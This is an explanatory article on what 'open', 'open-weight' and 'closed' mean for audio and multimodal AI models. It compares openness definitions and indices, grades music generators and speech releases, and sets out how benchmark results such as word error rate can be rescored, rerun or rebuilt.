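# Open, open-weight and closed audio and multimodal AI models: what the labels mean and whether test results can be reproduced

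## What do developers release, and what does it mean to repeat a test?

Audio AI models are neural networks that take in sound, produce sound, or do both. Multimodal models work with more than one kind of material, such as text, images and sound. Some companies and universities put nearly everything they made on the internet so that anyone can download and retrain the models, while others sell access and reveal little beyond test scores. The usual labels for these practices are "open", "open-weight" and "closed".

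An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's product or an API, an interface for sending inputs to a model on someone else's servers and getting outputs back. "Open" on its own has no settled meaning. Some developers call a model open when only its weights can be downloaded, and formal definitions disagree about how much more the word should require.

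### The models

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists Cohere Labs Transcribe, a downloadable model for 14 languages, as the most accurate system in its English ranking as of 27 March 2026. Speech synthesis turns text into speech. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (SII-OpenMOSS Team, 2026) describes one such model, MOSS-TTS, as able to imitate a voice that was not in its training data.

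An audio-language model takes in sound, usually with a text instruction, and answers in text or speech. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) presents one for speech, environmental sound and music. "Omni" models also take in images and video. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) says that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni accepts text, images, video and more than ten hours of audio, and answers in text or speech. Music generators make songs from a description or from lyrics. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and Zhao, 2026) reports generating a full song in under two seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

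### The parts of a release

Developers build a model in stages, and they can publish or withhold what each stage produces. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a release into 17 components, but a shorter list is enough for most purposes.

| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the network, as code. It tells a computer how to combine the weights with an input. |
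| Weights | The learned numbers. With them an outsider can run the model, inspect it and adapt it. One saved version is a checkpoint. |
| Inference code | The program that prepares an input, runs the model and turns the result into text or sound. |
| Training code | The program and settings that produced the weights from the data. It lets others repeat or alter the training. |
| Training data | The recordings, transcripts, images and text behind the weights. Outsiders can retrain on them, or search them for test questions. |
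| Evaluation code | The program that puts a test to the model and computes the score. |
| Evaluation data | The test items and their reference answers. |
| Documentation | Technical report, model card and data card, which record how the developer made the model and what it is suited to. |
| Licence | The terms that settle what people may legally do with each of the other parts. |

A model can be free to download and still have a licence that tightly restricts its use. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) lists the terms of the models it used. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B came under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use. Audio Flamingo 3 came under an NVIDIA licence for non-commercial use only, and GPT-4o was covered only by OpenAI's API terms. White and colleagues cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face, the main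 site for publishing models, had no licence.

A company may release different parts for different models. For a small Turkish speech synthesis model from PatientDesk AI, with 7.6 million weights, *Antalia-2 Mini* (2026) lists the weights, inference code and test program as public, and the training code and training data as private. For a second model, Alania-2, the company also keeps the weights private and offers the voice only through its API. *Alania-2* (2026) still gives the location of a public test program and of results for each system.

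### Download and API access

Downloading puts a fixed copy of the weights on the user's own machine. The user chooses the hardware and software, can run the same file again next year, and does not have to send private recordings to anybody. The developer cannot take the copy back. The user does need a machine with enough memory to hold the model, and the amount varies widely. ACE-Step 1.5 runs in less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. A model with hundreds of billions of weights, the scale the Qwen Team gives for Qwen3.5-Omni, needs hundreds of gigabytes at ordinary precision. Some developers also restrict access to the files. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a model for text, images and audio, describes a download page that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy.

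With an API, the user sends a recording to the operator's servers and gets back a transcript, an answer or a sound file. The operator picks the version of the model, the numerical precision and any filters, and can change them at any time. A model offered through an API is not necessarily closed, since hosting companies also sell access to models that anyone could download. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from a group of national AI institutes, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

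Models in the same family can differ in how open they are. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-Omni, but The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* reported that the model's successor launched only through Alibaba's own services, with no weights or licence. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) compared 30 model configurations in November 2026 and included Qwen-Omni models among both the 16 proprietary ones and the 14 it labels "open-source".

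### Benchmarks and word error rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for turning the outputs into a score. For the Open ASR Leaderboard, maintainers at Hugging Face and partner organisations took 12 collections of recorded speech, including audiobooks, company earnings calls and sessions of the European Parliament, each with a reference transcript. They run every system on the recordings, compare its transcripts with the references and rank the systems by average error. Despite its name, the leaderboard includes closed systems. In March 2026 it listed 86 systems, 74 of which the maintainers counted as "open-source". Benchmarks for audio-language models more often consist of questions about a recording. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers, while free answers often go to a model judge, an AI model that grades the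 outputs of other models.

The standard score for speech recognition is word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the transcript with the reference in the way that gives the fewest errors, and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "the last boat leaves from the north pier at noon", which is ten words, and the model wrote "the last boat leaves the south pier at noon today". The model dropped "from" (a deletion), replaced "north" with "south" (a substitution) and added "today" (an insertion), so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Lower is better. Insertions count as errors but do not lengthen the reference, so a model that adds many extra words can score above 100%. Cohere Labs Transcribe's average of 5.42% is roughly one error for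 every eighteen words.

WER weights all word errors equally. In the example, "south" would send a passenger to the wrong pier, while the missing "from" does no harm, but each error adds ten points.

Speech synthesis developers use the same formula indirectly. A speech recognition model transcribes the synthetic voice, and the scoring program compares that transcript with the input text. The result therefore depends partly on the recogniser, as Peng, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *SURE-EVAL*.

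### Rescoring, rerunning and rebuilding

A published score comes at the end of a chain of steps, and an outsider can try to repeat the chain from different starting points. Peng and colleagues write the chain as a formula. With words in place of their symbols, it reads:

score = metric(normalise(extract(predict(checkpoint, software, hardware, precision, settings, test set))))

The steps run from the innermost brackets outward. The model first produces raw outputs for the test set, and a program extracts the answer from each one. Normalisation then rewrites the transcripts to a common form, for instance by removing capitals and punctuation, which can itself change the score. The metric, such as WER, comes last. Peng and colleagues conclude that a score belongs to the checkpoint together with everything else inside the brackets, not to the checkpoint alone.

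**Rescoring** means computing a score again from saved outputs. It requires the output for each test item, the reference answers and the scoring code, but not the model. For a metric like WER, an ordinary laptop is enough. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, does not release the weights of four intermediate checkpoints and two control models, but it publishes their output for every recording so that others can recompute the reported error ranges. This was not possible for one test set, because the leaderboard's maintainer keeps it private and outsiders cannot rescore results without its reference transcripts.

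Rescoring catches mistakes in counting, unusual normalisation and badly chosen averages. It cannot show that the saved outputs came from the model in question, or that the developer didn't run the test several times and save the best attempt. What it can check also depends on which outputs the developer saved. PatientDesk AI published a transcript for each Antalia-2 Mini test clip, so an outsider can recompute the error rate. They would need the sound files to find out whether the recogniser misheard the synthetic voice.

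**Rerunning** a test means giving it to the same model again. This requires the test data, the settings, and either the weights or an API that still serves the same version. Most papers list only some of the settings, which include the exact revision of the checkpoint, the prompt, how the program cuts long recordings into pieces, the temperature (how much chance affects the choice of each next word) and the precision (the number of bits used to store each weight). NVIDIA released its omni model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in three precisions, and a score measured at one may not hold for the others. The International Network advises testers to save all inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code.

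A public release can contain everything needed to run a model and still be hard to get working. Peng and colleagues gave 18 public speech and audio releases to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to make each one run. On its own, Codex got 12 running in one attempt. With a structured workflow that guided it through the documentation and checked each stage, it got all 18 running. The Open ASR Leaderboard deals with this difficulty by asking contributors for scripts along with their own scores. The maintainers run the scripts in their own environment before they list a model.

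Two runs of the same model rarely match character for character, so testers have to decide beforehand what counts as the same result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three standards. Bitwise replay requires identical output, which is useful for finding software bugs. Task-level reproducibility allows the wording to vary as long as the score stays within a set tolerance. Statistical reproducibility, which the work recommends for research claims, requires averages over repeated runs to fall within a declared interval. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the International Network notes that outputs can still differ, for example because of how a provider groups requests into batches.

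**Rebuilding** means training the model again and testing the new copy. It requires the training data, the training code and enough computing power. Training normally starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, so the copy will have different weights and the comparison has to be statistical. Unlike the other methods, rebuilding tests whether the recipe in the paper produces a model as good as the original.

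The first obstacle to repeating a model's training is getting the data. Qwen3.5-Omni was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio and video, and nobody can rebuild it without that material or something equivalent. In music, copyright makes training data hard to share. *Muse* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic songs. The researchers had a language model write prompts and lyrics, used the commercial generator Suno V5 to turn them into full songs, and released the songs with the training and evaluation code, so anyone can retrain Muse. Making the dataset afresh would require Suno, which is a closed system.

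Computing power is the other obstacle. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the company used between 32 and 128 servers of H100 processors, depending on the stage of training. The largest audio stage used 242 million samples. NVIDIA published the training code, but the only data collection on its release list holds about 6.9 million samples for training on images, so an outsider with a thousand processors would still lack much of the data.

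The three methods are not cumulative, so a release can let outsiders rebuild a model without letting them rerun it. For 48 of the training runs in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of text models, the researchers published the recipes and evaluation outputs but had no clearance to release the weights. Outsiders can rescore those results or rebuild the models, but they cannot rerun the original models. With a typical open-weight model, they can rerun the model but not rebuild it.

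Even when developers release a complete recipe, the people most likely to check it may not be able to afford to run it. *Puro-2B* (2026) notes that a training pipeline can be fully reproducible yet too expensive for a small research group, and responds with a text model trained for under $5,090. The organisers of a 2026 academic music challenge made the task smaller instead. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), every entrant trains from scratch on the same Creative Commons recordings, and the models have to produce only ten seconds of instrumental music.

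## How do the main definitions decide whether a model is open?

Since 2023 several groups have published tests for openness, and two of these tests can give opposite results for the same model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tests by whether they place a model on a gradient, give it a score, or answer yes or no. The tests also use different criteria. Some depend largely on the licence, and one does not include it.

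An invented release, called the example model here, makes the differences between the definitions easier to see. A company puts a speech recognition model online. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence forbids commercial use. The company also publishes inference code with instructions, a model card, and a technical report that outlines the network and lists benchmark scores. It does not disclose which recordings it used for training, keeps the training and evaluation code private, and offers no API.

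### Degrees of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks releases on six levels by how much of a system outsiders can access. The levels come from a survey of systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes no news that the system exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
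| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from the user's own programs, sometimes with the option to adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some components held back | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | The text models BLOOM and GPT-J |

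The example model is downloadable, but it does not reach the top level because some components, above all the training data, are missing. Its licence does not affect its level, because the levels describe what people can obtain, not what they may do with it.

Solaiman treats screening users as a separate choice from the form of release. A developer can offer an app, an API or a download to everyone or only to approved people, but a fully open system is public by definition. Solaiman considers screening unreliable for downloads because approved users can pass the files on.

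The gradient is part of a debate about risk. Wider access lets more people audit a system and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also makes misuse harder to stop. Whether outsiders can reproduce a test result is a side issue in that debate. The standard for "fully open" is also fairly low, since it requires only basic access and documentation for each component, and the level of detail can vary.

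### Components and licences

White and colleagues built the Model Openness Framework to separate two things developers mean by "open". They use "completeness" for how many parts of the work a developer has released, and "openness" for whether the licence on each part lets people use, change and share it freely.

The framework sorts its components into three classes. Class III is the entry level, and each higher class adds to the one below.

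| Class | Components |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus training code, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, data preprocessing code, intermediate checkpoints |

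Sample outputs and metadata, both optional, bring the total to 17. To reach a class, a developer must release every required component under an open licence suited to its type, except training datasets, which may carry any licence or none. White and colleagues grade only completeness. They treat openness as yes or no, as it is for software, so a restrictive licence on any one Class III component disqualifies the whole release.

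The example model therefore gets no class, because its weights have a non-commercial licence and it has no data card. White and colleagues call models with such licences "source-available". The company could get the model into Class III without releasing any recordings if it put open licences on the weights, architecture code and documents, added a data card summarising the training data, and published its full evaluation results.

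The framework's emphasis on licences explains a disagreement over GPT-J and BLOOM. EleutherAI and BigScience, which made these models, both set out to work in the open, and Solaiman puts both models on the top level. White and colleagues rate GPT-J as open because EleutherAI released it under Apache 2.0. They rate BLOOM as only source-available because its OpenRAIL licence forbids certain harmful uses. BigScience documented BLOOM's training data in great detail, but under this framework documentation doesn't make up for a restriction on use.

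White and colleagues class weights as data, so they also think developers are wrong to release them under code licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Most permissive software licences do not mention data or settle whether people may modify and redistribute it. A developer might use that gap to demand royalties once many people depend on a model, though White and colleagues call this an untested legal grey area. They recommend an open-data licence such as CDLA-Permissive-2.0. GPT-J is an example of the practice they criticise, but they still accept weights under an approved software licence.

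Developers classify their own models by entering each component's licence in a web form, the Model Openness Tool, which works out the class and supplies a badge. Anyone can file a dispute, but no central body checks the entries.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software and approves licences that meet it. The definition requires developers to supply the source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to work on, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A trained model has no obvious equivalent of source code. After a long consultation, the Initiative published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024, which was still current in July 2026.

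The definition begins with four freedoms. People must be able to use a system for any purpose without asking, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. For that, the Open Source Initiative requires a developer to publish:

- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an approved licence
- the parameters, meaning the weights and similar settings, under approved terms
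- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The data information must describe all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must state where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list all training data that are publicly available or supplied by third parties, even for a fee, and state where to get them.

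The example model fails the requirements for code, weights and data information. The improved version that reached Class III of the Model Openness Framework would also fail, because that class does not require training code and asks for only a summary of the data. The same model, with the same permissive licence, can therefore be "open" under one scheme but not "open source" under the other.

Volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition on twelve text and code models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative's page of answers to common questions, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, presents these results as part of the drafting process, not as certification. The Initiative reviews legal documents but does not rule on individual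 AI systems.

Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues that a standard for AI needs a compliance process for the systems themselves as well as for their licences. For example, the definition does not say how close a rebuilt speech recogniser's error rate would have to be to count as "substantially equivalent", and nobody has the job of checking.

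### Should the definition require the data?

Critics object most to the rule that a developer can withhold training data and still comply. The Open Source Initiative divides data into four kinds. Open data can be freely copied and reshared. Public data can be inspected while they stay online. Obtainable data are available from someone else, perhaps for a fee. Unshareable data include medical records and other personal information, and for these a detailed description is enough. The Initiative's answers tell developers to share open data, but the definition requires only a list of the data and where to find them.

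The legal argument for this compromise is strong. Laws that let a developer train on copyrighted material often forbid passing that material on. Privacy rules give people control over information about their health. A work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another, so a developer may be confident that it can legally use a recording but unable to promise that users abroad can. All Things Open adds that requiring developers to publish training data could push them into breaking copyright law and would restrict open-source AI to smaller datasets. The Initiative also wants open-source AI to exist in medicine, and gives the example of a hospital that uses the published description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The same example would apply to a speech recogniser trained on recorded consultations.

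The Initiative also argues that people seldom need the original data to modify a model. Its volunteer groups judged the code for training and data processing more important for this than the training and testing data. This is plausible for speech, since someone adapting a recogniser to a new accent will usually continue training from the published weights, using new recordings. The Initiative adds that its software definition has never required that outsiders be able to rebuild a program exactly, only that nothing prevents them from doing so.

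The strongest argument for requiring developers to release training data is that researchers need it for experiments. In *The Missing Third Leg*, a thread on the Initiative's discussion forum, one contributor describes how academic researchers use a model like OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v2. They first reproduce it and check that its scores match the published ones, then change one thing and see whether the result improves. Without the training data, they cannot reproduce the model. They also cannot tell what caused an improvement, because the new model differs from the original in both its training data and its method.

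The Initiative and its critics have different uses in mind. The Initiative's position is sound for adapting a model, because the weights and training code are most of what that requires. The critics are right about repeating an experiment, because someone with only a description of the data can at best train a similar model. If that model's error rate differs from the published one, nobody can tell whether the data, the recipe or chance caused the difference. The Initiative partly accepts this, saying that its definition enables full reproducibility but doesn't require it. A fully open model, released with its weights, training data, training code and evaluation code, goes further than the definition requires.

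Speech models offer some evidence of how much a data requirement would restrict open-source AI. *950,000 Hours of Speech Data for Open-Source* (2024) reported that no speech foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose one, had weights, code and training data all public under open-source terms. No such model would have met a strict definition at that time, which supports the Initiative's warning that a data requirement would leave open-source AI in a tiny niche. But the paper also found 950,000 hours of speech under suitable licences in the 24 official languages of the European Union, so a developer using only open data would have had plenty to start with. That is still less than a hundredth of the audio and video that Alibaba used for Qwen3.5-Omni.

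The compromise had support beyond companies with data to hide. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reported endorsements from Mozilla, Bloomberg's engineering team and EleutherAI. EleutherAI had published the Pile, the dataset behind its own text models, so it would have easily met a stricter rule.

### Scores and open-washing

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, argue against a single dividing line between open and closed models because any test with one deciding feature invites abuse. If the licence is the only test, a company can release the weights under an open licence, keep the rest secret and still get credit for openness. This practice is called open-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. The two researchers compare it to fair-trade coffee, where large companies adopted the label and the standard weakened.

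Their alternative has 14 dimensions:

- Availability: the source code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights of the version tuned to follow instructions.
- Documentation: the code, the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet.
- Access: an installable package, an API and the licence.

Assessors mark each dimension as open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0), and link every judgement to public evidence. For image generators, watermarking and prompt filtering replace the two instruction-tuning dimensions.

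Liesenfeld and Dingemanse applied this to 40 text generators and six image generators that their makers described as open. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered their weights and little else. BloomZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, scored near the top. Llama 2, which Meta had introduced as open source, scored badly. Meta had shared scripts for running the model but none of the training code, and described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

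White and colleagues refuse to call BLOOM open because of its licence, but Liesenfeld and Dingemanse give that licence full marks. They accept responsible-AI licences as well as those approved by the Open Source Initiative, and suggest that a licence that prohibits harmful uses may be better for all but the least risky systems.

The example model scores about 4.5 out of 14, if its one set of weights counts as both the base model and the final one. It gets a full point for its final weights and half a point each for code, base weights, code documentation, architecture, preprint, model card and package. The base weights get only half because that dimension also covers whether the training procedure is open to inspection. The model gets nothing for the peer-reviewed paper, datasheet, API, licence or either of the two data dimensions. Another assessor might give it 4 or 5.

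The total score gives every dimension equal weight. A peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the whole training set, and a company can earn half a point by offering a paid API. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity and say that other users may want to give the data more weight. They also predict that companies will lobby for a scheme in which the easiest dimensions count most.

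Accusing a company of open-washing is partly a claim about its motives. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that many providers withhold information on their data to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny. Their survey is good evidence of what companies withheld, but weaker evidence of why. White and colleagues also use the term, but attribute some of the mislabelling to honest confusion about what software licences cover. Some cases are hard to excuse as confusion. For example, Dingemanse (2025) criticised the privacy company Proton for advertising its assistant Lumo as fully open source and based on open-source language models, without saying which models.

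### Indices since 2025

In February 2025 Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the European Open Source AI Index, a public database at Radboud University in the Netherlands, as a successor to their framework. It covers text, image, code, audio and video models. The 14 criteria in its December 2025 version differ from the original dimensions in two important ways. Weights now need only be freely available, whatever the developer discloses about training. The licence criterion accepts only licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, and it also covers the data and the training code. The example model would do well on both weights criteria and fail on data, training code and licence.

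By August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed only 12 criteria. It had dropped the ones for a package and an API, so a model no longer scores higher for being easy to install or reachable over the internet.

Each entry in the European Open Source AI Index gives short reasons for its grades. The *Whisper* entry records public weights under an MIT licence, incompletely documented data sources and undisclosed training code. These reasons can contain mistakes. The entry for *Omnilingual ASR*, a speech recogniser from Meta, describes the CC-BY-4.0 licence as approved by the Open Source Initiative, but White and colleagues point out that the Initiative's list does not include open-content licences of this kind.

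A good grade for data also needs careful reading. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) distinguishes four things a developer might disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, and the full dataset. The index accepts any one of them. A list of sources helps a musician or publisher find out whether a developer used their work, but nobody can retrain a model from it. *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* (Kalra, 2025) argues that researchers, lawyers and artists need different things from openness, so no single weighting suits them all. *MusGO* (Kalra and Dingemanse, 2025), a framework for music generators, therefore splits its criteria into essential and desirable ones.

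The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published its Openness Index in December 2025. Under its *Openness Index Methodology*, a model can earn up to three points on each of six components. These are access to the weights, their licence, access to the data, the data's licence, disclosure of the method, and release of the training code. The total out of 18 becomes a score out of 100. The example model gets three points for its weights, none for its non-commercial licence, none for data, and about two for its technical report, which makes 5 out of 18, or 28 out of 100.

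A closed model with an API and an equally informative report would score 4 out of 18, because an ordinary API already earns two of the three points for access to weights. Downloadable weights add one more point on this index, while a licence without meaningful limits adds three. This weighting may suit a business that wants to build a product, but it suits researchers much less, because a download lets them rerun a test on exactly the same model and a non-commercial licence seldom prevents that. Artificial Analysis (2025) does not present a high score as the right target for every developer, and accepts that safety, competition and regulation can justify secrecy.

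The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose, not on whether their models are open. It uses 100 indicators, and a company can earn points without releasing a model. One indicator in the first edition was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the average for the ten developers in that edition, from October 2023, as 37 out of 100. The follow-up six months later covered 14 developers with the same indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, then introduced new indicators, including some on how companies acquire data. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers scored 13 companies and also made several older indicators harder to meet. A company's 2025 score is therefore not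 directly comparable with an earlier one. The company behind the example model would lose points for not disclosing its data, but its score would not show whether the model is open.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Verdict on the example model | Main reason | Evaluation code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gradient | Downloadable, one level below the top | Outsiders can get the weights but not the data | Counts evaluation results, with no separate place for code or test data |
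| Model Openness Framework | No class, source-available | Non-commercial licence, no data card | Requires both from Class II upwards |
| Open Source AI Definition | Not open source | Licence, training code and data information all fall short | Requires testing code, but not test data |
| Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's dimensions | About 4.5 out of 14 | Weights public, most other dimensions partial or closed | No dimension for either |
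| European Open Source AI Index | Open on weights, closed on data, training code and licence | Separate grade for each criterion | No criterion for either |
| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | 28 out of 100 | Full marks for access to weights, none for licence or data | No component for either |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | No verdict on the model | Scores the company's disclosures | Scores disclosure, not release |

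The Model Openness Framework gives evaluation materials far more weight than the other main definitions do. At Class II, the inference code must include everything needed to replicate the model's benchmark results, though developers may leave out a widely available test set if they name it and its version. Even at Class III, developers must publish in full any benchmark they made and release the raw evaluation outputs under an open licence. The rule on raw outputs is unusually useful for rescoring, but it applies only to developers who choose to seek a badge.

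Basdevant and colleagues also list evaluation code and evaluation datasets among the parts of a model, but they describe the parts without setting a standard. The Open Source AI Definition requires developers to publish any validation and testing code they used. No criterion in Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's dimensions, the European index or the Artificial Analysis index covers the release of the program that produced a benchmark score.

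## How open are the audio and multimodal models that carry the label?

Developers who call an audio model open usually publish its weights and the code to run it, but rarely its training data. The most thorough evidence comes from music generation, where a 2025 study graded the openness of 16 models part by part. For speech and multimodal models, the evidence comes from individual releases, some of which leave out a component that the published results depend on.

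### Sixteen music generators

The study is *MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues, 2025), short for Music-Generative Open AI, from a team based mostly at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. The team started from Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 14 dimensions, removed the ones about instruction tuning and cut the list to 11. Then, over eight weeks, 110 people linked to music information retrieval, a field that studies music by computer, answered an anonymous questionnaire. For each category, they read a description of a fully open model, rated the category's relevance from 1 to 5, and said whether they agreed with the description.

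Respondents rated source code, training data and weights highest, each with a median of 5. Nearly 80% fully agreed with the descriptions for weights and code. For training data, 67% agreed and 30% agreed only in part, and some respondents raised the problem of sharing music that belongs to rights holders. An API had the least support, with 39% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The sample leaned towards male academics in Europe and North America, so the ratings mostly reflect what researchers want from a release, and musicians might have answered differently.

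After the survey, Batlle-Roca and colleagues settled on 13 categories. Eight are essential: source code, training data, model weights, code documentation, training procedure, evaluation procedure, research paper and licence. Five are desirable: a model card, a datasheet describing the data, an installable package, an application for users, and a web page with sound examples. The team added the evaluation category because respondents noticed that the draft did not cover how developers test their models. Essential categories are graded closed, partial or open, while desirable ones are marked present or absent.

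The team also turns the essential grades into a score out of 100, which it uses only to rank the models. Code, data and weights are worth 2 points each because respondents rated them highest, and the other five categories are worth 1 each, for a total of 11.

The MusGO project page does not give the value of a partial grade, but it can be worked out from the order in which the page ranks the models. Jukebox and MusicLDM each have full grades worth 6 points and partial grades in categories worth another 5. VampNet has full grades worth 8 points and a partial grade in one category worth 1. If a partial grade earns a fraction p of a category's points, Jukebox and MusicLDM each get 6 + 5p and VampNet gets 8 + p. The page ranks VampNet between the other two, which is possible only if all three tie. So 6 + 5p = 8 + p, and p is one half, the same value that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use.

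Moûsai, a text-to-music model from ETH Zürich and partner institutes, appears to earn 6 points. Full grades for training procedure, paper and licence give it 3. Partial grades for code documentation and evaluation add 1, and partial grades in two of the double-weighted categories add 2. Its score is then 100 × 6/11, or 54.5. The same arithmetic gives these totals for all 16 models:

| Points out of 11 | Score | Models |
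|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | MusicGen, Stable Audio Open |
| 9.5 | 86.4 | JASCO, GANSynth, Musika |
| 8.5 | 77.3 | MusicLDM, VampNet, Jukebox |
| 8 | 72.7 | RAVE |
| 6 | 54.5 | Moûsai |
| 2.5 | 22.7 | Diff-A-Riff, Music ControlNet, MusicLM, Noise2Music |
| 2 | 18.2 | DITTO-2, MeLoDy |

The developers of the six lowest-scoring models published no source code, weights, code documentation or suitable licence. These models got their points for research papers and for at least partial descriptions of how they were trained and tested.

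Developers were most open about the training procedure, for which 11 models got full grades and five got partial ones. They were least open about data, for which only Stability AI's Stable Audio Open got a full grade. Five models got a full grade for their evaluation procedure (MusicGen, Stable Audio Open, JASCO, MusicLDM and RAVE). For the other 11, developers often did not provide the test data or details of how they ran the test. Under MusGO's detailed criteria, a full grade for evaluation requires a complete description of the test data, metrics and process. It does not require developers to publish the clips the model generated for the test, which outsiders would need for rescoring.

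Under the framework, a model can get a full grade even if the law bars the developer from sharing the training data, provided the developer gives detailed information about every source. This rule makes a full grade possible for companies that train on licensed recordings, but it also means that a full grade doesn't guarantee that anyone else can retrain the model.

The rule made no difference to the 2025 results, because Stable Audio Open's data are available. It could easily matter for MusicGen, though, because training data is the only essential category in which that model lacks a full grade. Meta obtained the music through legal agreements. If it described every source in detail, MusicGen would score 100 even though outsiders still could not download the music.

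One team member graded each model and two others checked the grades. The team mainly picked models whose developers claimed some form of openness, plus a few popular ones, so the proportions do not describe music generators in general. The newest of the 16 models dates from 2024, so the sample omits later releases such as Muse, whose synthetic songs are public. Kalra and Dingemanse built on this work to double the number of audio models in the European Open Source AI Index.

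### Speech and multimodal releases

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is a typical open-weight release, with gaps in its training code and data that fully open rebuilds such as OLMoASR try to fill. Newer multimodal releases often follow the same pattern. On 27 October 2026 the American company Liquid AI released LFM3, a family of six models with about 2 billion weights each, which between them handle text, images and audio. According to *Introducing LFM3* (2026), the company offers both the finished models and the base model from which it developed them, so researchers can compare them and see what the later training changed. Liquid AI says it used 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pre-training and included more mathematics, scientific papers and code than before. It does not identify the datasets, so nobody could rebuild LFM3 from this description.

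Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a large multimodal model, in October 2026. *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (gen-ai.news, 2026) says readers can download, run and adapt the model without special agreements, but also that the licence terms were not available at the time of writing. Without those terms, readers can't confirm the first claim, so "open-weight" is the only safe description until they have checked the licence.

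*Vagdhenu* (2026) describes a much smaller project at the open end of the range, a speech synthesis system that chants Sanskrit verse. Its author published the voice model, the training scripts, and about 5.3 hours of recordings in 1,467 clips. The recordings are of the author's own voice, so no other speaker had to consent to their release. Outsiders can use these materials to repeat this stage of the training, but the system builds on existing base models, and the release does not include the data used to train them.

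ElevenLabs, an American voice company, sells access to its closed speech synthesis model Flash v2.5 and does not publish the weights. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) describes all the major competitors in this market as proprietary businesses that sell access through an API.

| Model | What outsiders can get | What the developer holds back | Licence on the weights | Type |
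|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vāgdhenu (Sanskrit chant, 2026) | Weights, training code, recordings | Data behind the base models | Permissive | Close to fully open |
| MusicGen (Meta) | Weights, training code, documented evaluation | The licensed music | CC BY-NC 4.0, non-commercial | Open-weight |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | Weights, inference code | Training code, full list of data | MIT | Open-weight |
| Voxtral Small and Voxtral Mini (Mistral, July 2025) | Weights | Training data | Apache 2.0 | Open-weight |
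| LFM3 (Liquid AI, October 2026) | Base and finished weights | Training data, beyond a general description | Not named in the announcement | Open-weight |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | Weights | Not clear from early notices | Not named in early notices | Open-weight |
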